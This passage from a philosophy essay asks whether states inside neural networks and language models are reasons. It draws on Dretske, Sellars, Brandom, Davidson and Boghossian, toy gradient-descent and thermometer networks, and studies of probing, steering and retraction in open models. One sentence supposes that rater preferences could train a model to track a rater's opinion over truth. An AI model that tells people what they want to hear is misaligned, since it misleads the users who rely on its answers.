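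Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from design and feedback as well as from evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes his account as holding that internal states can represent things if they play reliable roles in successful behaviour that learning, or a similar process, has stabilised. The system must also exploit the relation between its states and the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to particular places. Cells for adjacent places are strongly connected, and in several models of route planning the rat uses those connections to find short paths. BERT's activations for colour words also partly mirror the similarities between the colours, but this may be a coincidence unless it helps to explain the model's successes.

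### Gradient descent with one weight

Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as scoring the network on individual examples and slightly adjusting its parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. A network with a single adjustable weight shows how the process can recruit an indicator.

The network multiplies a hidden state h by a weight w to produce an output y = wh. On each training example, h is 1 if a feature F is present and 0 otherwise. The target t, which is the output that the trainer wants, is also 1 if F is present and 0 otherwise. If the error is ½(t − y)², its slope with respect to w is −(t − wh)h, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each example changes the weight by

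Δw = 0.1 (t − wh) h

The weight starts at 0. The first example with F adds 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.1, the second adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.09, and the weight becomes 0.19. After n such examples it is

w = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.65 after ten examples and 0.99 after 44. Examples without F change nothing, because h is 0.

At the start of training, h tracks F perfectly but has no effect on the output. The weight then grows because h covaries with F. If h had been active only when F was absent, h and t would never have been 1 together, and the weight would have stayed at 0. After training, the current value of h triggers the output, and the examples that built the weight are the structuring cause.

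The same rule covers the cows and horses. Suppose h is 1 for both animals and the target is 1 only for cows. Each cow raises the weight by 0.1(1 − w), and each horse lowers it by 0.1w. If nine in ten of the animals are cows, the weight settles around 0.9, where the two effects balance. The state indicates only "cow or horse", but "cow" is the better candidate for its content because cows strengthened the link and horses weakened it. Dretske's rat learned from rewards instead of labelled targets, but Rupert counts backpropagation, which computes these adjustments across many layers, among the processes that can turn an indicator into a mental representation.

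Sometimes the learning history fits more than one content equally well. If every cow in the training data stood on grass and no horse did, the adjustments would be the same whether the state responded to the cow or the grass. Dretske discussed a similar problem with bacteria whose internal magnets point them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnets' function might be to indicate the magnetic field or to indicate oxygen-free water. If someone moves a bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it makes a mistake only on the second reading.

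For language models, the question is often whether internal states represent things or only words. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), for example, asks whether a model's activations represent grapefruits and governments or merely words and sentence structures. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's account to the vectors that one algorithm learns for words, and concludes that they describe the contexts in which the words appear. This conclusion is natural if the training signal depends only on text. A state that responds to "coconut" might then serve as a reason for predicting "palm" without representing coconuts.

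### Training in the Pythia models

In the one-weight network, F is at first readable but has no effect, and later it has an effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for both stages in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved during training. Xun studied six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The models were tested on four families of tasks with controlled contrasts between answers.

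Xun trained a probe for the target feature at each point. The probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xun then scored the models' preference for the designated answer on the same scale. This score rose much later, from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest model and from 0.53 to 0.97 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model with 1 billion parameters reached only 0.71.

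Finally, Xun steered the models by adding a vector of length one along the probe's direction, and compared the change in preference with the changes from random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average, and so indistinguishable from chance. Four of the other five effects were negative, the opposite of the expected direction, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, was in the expected direction but had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48, though Xun considers it unlikely to have produced the four early negative ones.

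The results fit the first stage well, since the feature was readable long before the models gave good answers. Xun didn't test the models before step 1,000, however, so training may not have made it readable. The second stage never clearly appeared along the probe's direction. In the largest model, the component of the activations along that direction grew 57-fold during training, but the effect of pushing the activations along it stayed close to zero. A follower of Dretske might conclude that training never recruited the state to produce the answer.

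That conclusion would be premature, because a null result for one direction doesn't show that the information is unused. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own preferences separated the cases almost perfectly, so information about the target was evidently reaching the output. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose F is 1 or 0, n is random noise, and two hidden units have the values

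h1 = F + n and h2 = n

A probe can recover F exactly by computing h1 − h2. The network's output is

y = h1 + h2 = F + 2n

which is higher by 1 when F is present. Steering along the probe's direction adds some amount α to h1 and subtracts the same amount from h2, so y doesn't change at all. The network uses F, though noisily, and the steering test still gives a null result. The probe needs h2 to cancel the noise, but the later computation combines the units differently.

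The models may also use the information at another layer or token position. Xun averaged the effect over prompts, so opposite effects on different prompts would have cancelled out. In the two largest models, measurement noise exceeded the biggest effect Xun found anywhere in the study. The intervention is less likely to have been too weak, because the effect stayed flat at every strength Xun tried. Xun accepts that the result doesn't rule out steering, and presents it as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. To test for recruitment itself, a researcher would have to find the directions that later layers read and follow those connections through training.

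### A duplicate without a history

Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave exactly as the person does, but learning would not have recruited any of its states, so on Dretske's view it would have no beliefs or reasons. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, asks us to suppose that someone, perhaps oneself, came into existence five minutes ago. We would still readily explain this person's actions by citing their reasons.

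The same problem arises for networks. A random number generator could, by a fluke, produce the exact weights of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both, yet on this view only the trained model would have reasons. An ordinary copy of the trained model would have them too, because its weights come from the original's training.

Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that it could acquire some by learning from feedback. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the role of history by questioning the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. We ordinarily infer that whatever acts like a thinker is one, because acting that way by accident is so improbable, but the thought experiment stipulates the accident. This weakens the appeal to intuition, but it doesn't explain why citing Swampman's reasons should predict its behaviour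 so well.

Critics of the history view prefer to look at the system as it is now. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a state's role in an abstract causal model of the computation captures its content, at least in some cases. The duplicate would then share the original's contents. But this is close to the view that causal use marks the difference, and it again requires a way to say which task the system is performing.

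### Whether meaning explains the link

Ludwig also argues that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires meaning too late for that meaning to explain anything. C acquires the function of indicating F only when it has come to cause M. By then the link between C and M exists, so the function can't explain how it formed. The link formed because C previously indicated F. That is only a fact about correlation, and almost everything that lasts for a while indicates something.

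Gradient descent illustrates the objection. At the first update in the one-weight network, h has no function. Each later update depends on the present values of h, w and t, and would be the same however w had reached its value. The process may not even require h to be a reliable indicator. The weight changes in response to particular examples on which h and t were both 1, so it would reach the same value whether they matched by coincidence or because of a law of nature.

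Dretske replied that a state's content at least points to the explanatory facts, and Ludwig answered that we could then cite those facts directly. Dretske's reply may still be enough for interpretability. If "h means F" is shorthand for a claim about why the link grew, that claim can be true of one state and false of another that correlates with F just as closely.

Other critics object that the explanation is too general. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports the common complaint that Dretske explains why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not what meaning contributes on each occasion. For example, someone refused a loan wants to know what counted against their application, but the history of the model's weights explains only why low income counts against applicants in general.

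Ludwig adds that beliefs have no fixed effects. Someone who believes you have insulted them may hit you, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want, so rewarding a single movement can't be how the belief got its content. Gradient descent handles this better than rewarding the rat with food, because it can adjust all the connections from a state at once and across many contexts, but it needs connections to adjust. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that Dretske's learning step presupposes the causal and functional organisation that it should explain. The one-weight network had a hidden unit, a path to the output and a target before learning began. This is a problem for the view as an account of how representation first arises, but less of a problem for the claim that learning can distinguish a state that drives an output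 from one that merely tracks an input.

### Whether reward makes something a reason

Even a complete history of a link may not show that a state's content counts in favour of the output. Ludwig points out that citing someone's reasons also shows what could be said for the action from that person's point of view, and finds it unclear whether Dretske's account provides for this. In the one-weight network, the target is just a number somebody chose. If a lender had always set credit limits by alphabetical position, gradient descent on the lender's records would recruit alphabetical position as it would otherwise recruit income. The two histories would have the same form, but alphabetical position would not support a higher limit.

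A defender can reply that training sets a standard of success and that F supports the output by that standard. This reply is more convincing when the training signal depends on the quality of the outputs. Williams contrasts pre-training, which stabilises probable text, with fine-tuning, which selects against some outputs because their meaning is inappropriate. If raters mark down false answers, training may recruit a state that indicates falsehood, and falsehood does count against an answer. But if the raters also prefer answers that agree with them, training may recruit a state that indicates the rater's opinion, and that opinion doesn't count in favour of an answer's truth.

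The plausibility bias in judgements of logical validity raises the same difficulty. Harding's test excludes plausibility as a reason, but if plausibility was a sign of validity in the training text, a model may have learned to rely on it because of that correlation. Plausibility would then count as one of the model's reasons because of how the model learned, even on a set of arguments where it doesn't indicate validity. Learning can explain why a consideration influences a network, but whether the consideration is a good reason also depends on the standard that training applied and on whether the old correlation still holds.

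### What finished weights reveal

Someone who has only the finished network cannot recover most of this history. A weight of 0.65 in the one-weight network could come from ten examples at a learning rate of 0.1, from long training in which the target was 1 for 65% of the time when h was active, or from a person who typed in the number.

In the credit network, training can remove the evidence of an earlier dependence. Suppose its designers start both weights at zero and train them to produce the limit 2x1, using the average update over all applicants and a learning rate of 0.1. Since rent correlates with income at 0.9, it also predicts the limit, and the early updates raise both weights. After 20 updates, income has a weight of 1.17 and rent has 0.80. Rent adds nothing once the network has the right weight on income, so later updates reduce rent's weight, and after 500 updates the weights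 are 1.99 and 0.01. An intervention at that point would correctly show that the network hardly uses rent, but not that it once relied on rent heavily.

Some training histories are still very improbable given a network's weights. If a network has units that detect a feature and connections that pass the result to suitable outputs, training almost certainly shaped them. It is much harder to tell from the weights which of several correlated features in the training data was responsible. To find out, researchers need the training data, copies of the network from earlier in training, or a second network trained on data in which the features are not correlated.

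The records can also be wrong. Xun found that a widely copied set of checkpoints for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model contained identical weights under different labels. A separate report found the files identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Xun caught the error by comparing the files' contents and used a sound set instead. A researcher who trusted the labels would have concluded that the model learned nothing in its first 6,300 steps.

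## The view that a reason requires inference

A network's learning history may explain why alphabetical position raises an applicant's credit limit, but it doesn't make alphabetical position a reason to lend more. More generally, followers of Sellars and Brandom think a description of causes, present or past, never shows by itself that something is a reason. They hold that a reason is something from which a thinker draws a conclusion, and that people can draw conclusions well or badly, whereas an effect just follows its cause.

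### Thermometers and parrots

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argues that "This is green", said by someone looking at a leaf, expresses knowledge only if the speaker recognises the report's authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. The speaker must also produce these words reliably in front of green things in normal light, but Sellars thinks this is not enough. Reliability gives the report some authority, since anyone who hears it can infer that something green is nearby, but a thermometer's reading has the same kind of authority. Sellars likens the view that reliability is enough to the "thermometer view", which the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised.

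This seems to start a regress, because people could learn that their reports are reliable only from earlier observations, which would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replies that those earlier observations need not have been knowledge when they happened. A child may at first say "green" much as a thermometer registers heat, and later remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that their reports are reliable. Calling the child's later state knowledge does more than describe it, because it places the state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. On this view, researchers could describe every weight and activation in a network without having said whether any of them is a reason.

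Brandom's best-known example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as a person does, but iron also sorts damp surroundings from dry ones, by rusting. The parrot doesn't understand that being red implies being coloured, that being green all over rules out being red, or that being a ripe tomato supports it. According to Brandom, a state means "red" only if it has a place in a network of inferences like these. A unit in an image classifier could have a causal use and a suitable learning history and still lack a place in such a network.

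Language models are harder to dismiss, because they readily state what follows from something being red. People disagree about whether the models' steps from one state to the next are inferences or only resemble inferences.

### Davidson's climber

Someone who accepts all this can still agree with Davidson that reasons are causes, and deny only that being a cause is enough to make something a reason. Davidson's opponents in the 1960s argued that reasons could not be causes, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and wanting to switch on a light already involves the idea of switching it on. Davidson replied that logical ties hold between descriptions, not events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but it can still describe a real causal link between a dropped match and the fire.

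Davidson later described a case that is a problem for his own account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They favoured letting go and they caused it, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for a reason to cause an action.

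If we could remove the climber's belief that loosening his grip would free him, he would stay calm and hold on. This would show that the belief has a causal use, but not whether it was his reason for letting go. Changing the belief might tell us more. Suppose he thought instead that he could free himself only by unclipping a hook. A climber acting for that reason would reach for the hook, while the nervous climber's hand would probably loosen as before. Harding's demand that behaviour change in an expected way is useful for the same reason. It helps less if the accident happens to follow the content of the belief, for example if nerves made the climber's hands do whatever he was picturing.

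### Basing and taking

Epistemologists face the same problem with beliefs. When someone holds a belief because of certain evidence, epistemologists call the link between the belief and the evidence the basing relation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gives the example of a student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation but still answers correctly, so the student does not hold the answer because of the explanation.

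Chacón Sartori argues that language models lack this link. In one experiment, a model recommended ways to make compiled programs run faster and explained why each should work. Only 41% of the explanations matched the measured changes, but about 72% of the recommendations succeeded. When the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network, 90% of its explanations were accurate, but only 60% of its actions helped. In one case, it correctly diagnosed unstable training but chose a remedy that increased the network's error by 52%.

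These results show that an accurate explanation can occur without a successful action, and vice versa, but they do not show that the model failed to act on its explanations. A doctor who prescribes an effective drug because of a mistaken theory has still based the prescription on that theory, and a doctor who acts on a correct diagnosis may still choose a treatment that fails. To test whether the model based its recommendation on its explanation, a researcher would need to change the explanation, or the internal state behind it, and see whether the recommendation changed too.

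Even a positive result would not rule out accidents like the climber's. Boghossian proposes a condition on inference that would exclude them. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Even if the climber takes something to support loosening his hand, that is not why it loosens. The condition also allows for bad inferences. As Gottlieb and colleagues point out, someone who takes a poor reason to be a good one has still taken it to be a reason, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent has still seen the stick.

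However, it is hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief, such as "the reading supports the diagnosis", it looks like another premise. The thinker would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this kind of regress in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Boghossian denies that taking requires thinkers to represent their own thoughts, which makes the condition less demanding but also makes it less clear what a researcher should look for inside a network.

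### Less demanding accounts of inference

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that basic inferences don't require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe their account, one state leads to another by inference if both have a sentence-like structure, a built-in rule applies to them because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to produce the transition. One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", and it applies in the same way to thoughts about black chairs and brown couches. The rule can also be fallacious, such as one that goes from "X is G" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is F".

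Behaviour alone can't show whether a system has a rule, because a system may have a rule and often break it through error, or fit a rule perfectly without having it. Interpretability researchers would have to find out whether the structure of a model's states drives its transitions. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found little sign of such structure in transformers, but those studies were of earlier models and are weak evidence about current ones.

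Cameron Buckner's account requires still less. He describes lions that do not normally hunt giraffes but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she judges the scene similar to past ones in which the hunt was safe, and attacks. Buckner counts this as an inference and regards inference as a refined form of association. The lioness's judgment can be wrong, for instance if the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe's legs.

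If a transformer recognised a new case by its similarity to cases in its training data, it could be inferring by Buckner's standard. It would not be inferring by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard if the states involved had no sentence-like structure, or by Boghossian's if nothing in it amounted to taking one thing to support another.

### The argument that language models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues don't choose between these accounts. They distinguish inference from association by what can change a transition. Someone who eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomits may feel sick whenever they smell it again. Learning that the fish was poisoned, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't remove the association. Two other things can weaken it: extinction, which means meeting the smell repeatedly without getting sick, and counterconditioning, which pairs the smell with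 something pleasant. A belief that lutefisk is dangerous, by contrast, should disappear at the news. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between thoughts, and rational considerations can't, the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions.
3. So if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

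They defend the second premise by going through the ways people change a model's behaviour. They argue that further training on text is a form of extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously", but the link fades if the model is then trained on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together. Training on human ratings is counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. People can also adjust the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. This affects all outputs at once, much as electrodes in a brain might, so it doesn't change any particular transition directly.

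The remaining method is to talk to the model. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like giving it reasons. A model that reads 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 can complete 4 with 9, which they admit does not look much like associative learning. They also accept that "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a normative reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. But they argue that it can't be the model's motivating reason. Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, though on each account a person must believe something to act in light of it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation. So the model can't acquire a belief from a prompt, and the prompt can't give it a motivating reason.

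They also consider whether a prompt might change a model's thinking rationally by directing its attention. Susanna Siegel holds that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer notices only the weaknesses in a CV. We would have to know whether a model infers before we could know whether its attention is open to such criticism.

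The claims about training support the argument less than they may seem to. A teacher's marks can change how a student reasons, but this doesn't show that the student only associates. The argument holds only if nothing except training works, so it depends on the claim that prompts can't supply motivating reasons.

### Whether beliefs must lie in the weights

Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim that weights encode beliefs, but Chalmers says this only of dispositional beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people keep while asleep. Occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, would be in a network's activations, and a prompt can change those without altering a weight. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count active judgements as thoughts. Someone who sees a car swerve and jumps aside acts on a judgement formed a moment earlier, and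 it would be odd to deny that the judgement was a reason because it had not yet entered long-term memory.

They could reply that an active judgement is too brief to be a belief, but a transformer's states can last for a whole conversation. At each layer it stores key and value vectors for earlier tokens, which later tokens can draw on when relevant. This looks rather like a standing belief. It also fits the dispositional account of belief that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from Robert Stalnaker, on which people believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true. A model's dispositions depend on both its weights and its context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that the beliefs they inferred from models' answers changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, and concluded that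 it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the base model.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that so much depends on whether the weights change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that running a transformer block with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different MLP weights. Suppose that attention passes the vector a to the MLP when there is no context and a + δ when there is one. If W is the MLP's first weight matrix, then

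W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

In one dimension, with W = 2, a = 1 and δ = 0.5, the context raises the output from 2 to 3, as if W had become 3. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks.

The equivalence shows that a context can have the same effect on a block's output as a change to its weights. It does not show that prompts create beliefs, because the implied weight change differs for each token the block processes, and one could redescribe many ordinary calculations in this way. Still, if the weight change would count as a new belief, defenders of the frozen-weights argument need to explain why the context can't produce one.

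The best evidence on this question comes from a task in which a model must learn a particular user's preferences, which its weights can't contain. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights to a user, see which flight the user prefers, and try again, for five rounds. The models must work out how much the user cares about features such as price and the number of stops. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which updates its probabilities correctly after each choice. It matched the assistant's best recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on users' actual choices and about 33% for chance.

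Probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the first. When the researchers inserted a particular starting belief about the user into the first version, its recommendations partly changed, although no single token or layer accounted for the whole effect. Moving belief states from the first version into the second made the second's recommendations more accurate, though not as accurate as the first's. The weights stayed fixed during these conversations, so a model's activations can carry information about the user that the model gets from the context and uses to choose a flight.

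A belief should also respond properly to further evidence, and the states that models form in context don't always do so. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models that reach the same prediction by different routes, such as seeing individual outcomes or reading a summary of them. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. When the models were told a rate, it had the weight of 54 observations under one question, but no amount of evidence changed it under another question with the same correct answer. These models took in the information but did not weigh it as a good reasoner would.

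### Weak responsiveness to reasons

Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that current models already respond to reasons, at least weakly. She uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's standard, which an agent meets if it has a mechanism that would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and act on it, in at least one possible situation. The agent need not be especially intelligent or consistently rational. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone reviewing a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule covers every case, so a model has to weigh the considerations in each one. Sekatskaya also asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons could not respond to its own.

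Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide a model's outputs. A model computes a probability for each possible next token and samples one according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that even when a model writes several solutions and picks the most common, it doesn't evaluate them as competing reasons. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue similarly that models generate text from learned associations and merely appear to infer explanations, because they were trained on human writing that contains such inferences.

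Keshet is right that random sampling isn't choice, but sampling is only the last step. Any inference would take place earlier, when the network computes the probabilities. An ability learned from human text could still involve inference, since people also learn to reason partly from other people's reasoning.

Sekatskaya's standard is weak enough that some critics could accept most of it. A model could meet it in a single suitable situation while failing to respond to good reasons nearly everywhere else. The standard also requires the mechanism to recognise a reason, and the critics say this recognition is missing. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm. The warmth is a good reason to do so, but few people would say that the thermostat recognises it as one. We need a test of whether a system responds to the support that evidence gives, and not only to the evidence itself.

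### A broken thermometer

Such a test can use a defeater, a consideration that removes or outweighs the support for a conclusion. Suppose a model reads that a patient's thermometer shows 39.4°C and infers that the patient has a fever. It then reads that the thermometer is broken and has shown 39.4°C all week. This news removes the support that the reading gave, but it isn't evidence about the patient's temperature. A normal reading from a better thermometer would be evidence against a fever.

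Suppose 20% of the patients on the ward have a fever, and a working thermometer gives a high reading for 95% of those patients and 5% of the others. After a high reading, the probability of fever is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

If the thermometer is broken, the probability of fever should return to 0.2, not fall to zero. If a second, independent thermometer also gave a high reading, the probability would start at 0.99 and fall to 0.83 when the first one turned out to be broken, so the model should still answer "fever". *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, similarly describes an ideal reasoner as one that revises its beliefs when new evidence changes the structure of the inference and otherwise leaves them alone. News that the ward's clock is broken should therefore not change the probability.

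Two small networks show why the answers alone are not enough. Let r be 1 if the first thermometer's reading is high and 0 otherwise, and let s be the same for the second. Let b be 1 if the first thermometer is broken and 0 if it works. Each network answers "fever" if its score is at least 1:

- Network A: score = (1 − b)r + s
- Network B: score = r + s − b

When only the first reading is high, both networks answer "fever" but stop when b changes to 1. When both readings are high, both networks still answer "fever" after that change. If a researcher then changes r from 1 to 0 while the first thermometer is broken, Network A's score stays at 1 because it has stopped relying on that thermometer. Network B's score falls from 1 to 0, and it no longer answers "fever", because it was still using the reading and treated "broken" only as evidence against fever.

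The four views of what makes a state a reason predict different things about a language model that handles the case well.

| View | Predicted change after the news |
|---|---|
| Causal use | Probes can still recover the reading, but altering its state no longer changes the answer |
| Learning history | The state for "broken" cuts the reading off from the answer, because faulty instruments were poor guides in the training data |
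| Inference | The model stops treating the reading as support for a fever, and stops relying on that thermometer for other conclusions too |
| Interpretation | No particular internal change, provided the model's behaviour as a whole makes sense for someone who distrusts the thermometer |

Boghossian's condition suggests looking for a state that represents the reading as supporting the conclusion that there is a fever, and checking whether changing only this state changes the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would look for a rule that applies to any instrument and stops applying when the instrument is faulty. For Buckner, the fault might simply make the case more similar to remembered cases of misleading instruments.

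If the model merely associates "broken" with the absence of illness, it should resemble Network B, and a broken clock might also make it less likely to answer "fever". But behaving like Network A would not prove that it infers. Animals can learn through conditioning that a tone signals food only when a light is on, so associations can also depend on context. The evidence would be stronger if the model stopped relying on an unfamiliar instrument after reading one sentence about an unfamiliar fault, and relied on it again after learning that the sentence was a mistake. Experiments on intermediate steps that models don't write down also bear on whether their states work as premises. However, a part of a system may infer when the whole does not, as the human visual system arguably does when the person makes no inference.

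### Withdrawing support from a language model

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles the thermometer case, because it removes support for an answer without adding evidence against it. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5 and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still correct, because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

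Ten open-weight models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Writing a brief reason before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. On two sets of logic problems, the models were also worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one (30.9% against 81.3% on one set, 28.6% against 42.3% on the other). In a task that involved tracking events in short stories, they were slightly better at keeping the answer.

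If a researcher tested only the cases in which the answer should change, a score of 93.1% would look like responsiveness to reasons. But a model could score 100% on those cases with a much cruder rule, which is to reject whichever candidate the withdrawn statement named and choose the best of the others. The same rule would score 0% on the cases in which the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B comes close to this pattern, with 100% on the first kind of case and 17.1% on the second. Some of the written reasoning also fits the rule, since the named candidate drops out of the comparison altogether after losing its priority. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.8% and 91.1%, so the rule does not describe every model. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

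Attempts to improve the models also bear on the argument that they only associate. Telling them to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on answers that should stay the same by 8.6 percentage points in the priority task and by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on the priority task raised this accuracy by 44.5 points in that task, but by only 2.0 to 6.0 points in the others. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that conditioning had succeeded where a request to reconsider had mostly failed. The small transfer gives them some support, since a model that had learned to reassess evidence in general should have improved more on the other tasks. But fine-tuning also changed how the models responded to later withdrawals, which they received in a prompt while their weights were fixed.

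Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last input token to earlier parts of the conversation to see which parts the answers depended on. In the priority task, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy on preserved answers by 12.3 points, while blocking the model's first answer raised it by 0.9 points. The other tasks showed no consistent difference, and information could still reach the answer by other routes, so the researchers don't conclude that the models reassess the evidence. Changing the withdrawn statement would be more informative. After a model has processed the statement that B's priority no longer holds, a researcher could replace the internal state for "B has priority" with the one for "C has priority". The answer would stay the same if the model no longer uses the withdrawn statement, but the model would start to avoid C if it rejects whichever candidate lost priority.

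## The view that reasons are ascribed by an interpreter

According to the fourth view, no state is a reason by itself. We ascribe beliefs and desires together because together they make sense of what a person does. For example, someone who sees dark clouds takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain, want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas help. A person who enjoyed getting wet might see the same clouds and leave the umbrella at home. On this view, a researcher who finds a state that helps produce an output still has to work out what part it plays in the best interpretation of the whole system.

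### Radical interpretation

Davidson set out this approach in 1973 and called it radical interpretation. Chalmers quotes the version Lewis gave a year later, in which we know every fact about a man named Karl as a physical system and must work out what he believes, desires and means by his words. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. Chalmers proposes a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

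Behaviour always fits more than one interpretation. If Karl utters a certain word whenever it rains, he may be reporting rain, or he may think the weather is dry and want to mislead us. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how Davidson and Lewis narrow the options. Under the principle of charity, Davidson's interpreter must assume that most of Karl's beliefs are true and fit together, at least on obvious matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. Under Lewis's version, we should attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made ourselves, given his evidence and training.

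The two thermometer networks show how much an interpreter can learn from behaviour. When the first thermometer is broken, Network A ignores it, whereas Network B subtracts a point from its score. If the broken thermometer reads normal and the second reads high, Network A scores 1 and answers "fever", but Network B scores 0 and does not. We can't explain Network B's answer by interpreting it as distrusting the broken thermometer, but we can explain all its answers, including this one, by interpreting it as taking a broken thermometer to be a sign of health. Changing the internal state for the reading led to the same conclusion, but the interpreter reaches it without looking inside either network.

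Behaviour can't settle every case, though. A third network could store the answer that Network A gives to each of the eight possible inputs. Davidson's interpreter would have to ascribe the same reasons to both networks. Lewis's interpreter could use the internal difference to tell them apart, but would then need a principle for deciding which internal differences matter.

A common objection, made by DeVita in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that the view ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. For example, we can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Defenders can reply that an interpretation must explain a system's behavior better than a simpler account does, and a simpler account of the thermostat is easy to find. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies a similar standard to language models by asking whether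 their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. It finds suggestive evidence in how models play games but leaves the question open.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition would not be enough either, since a system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

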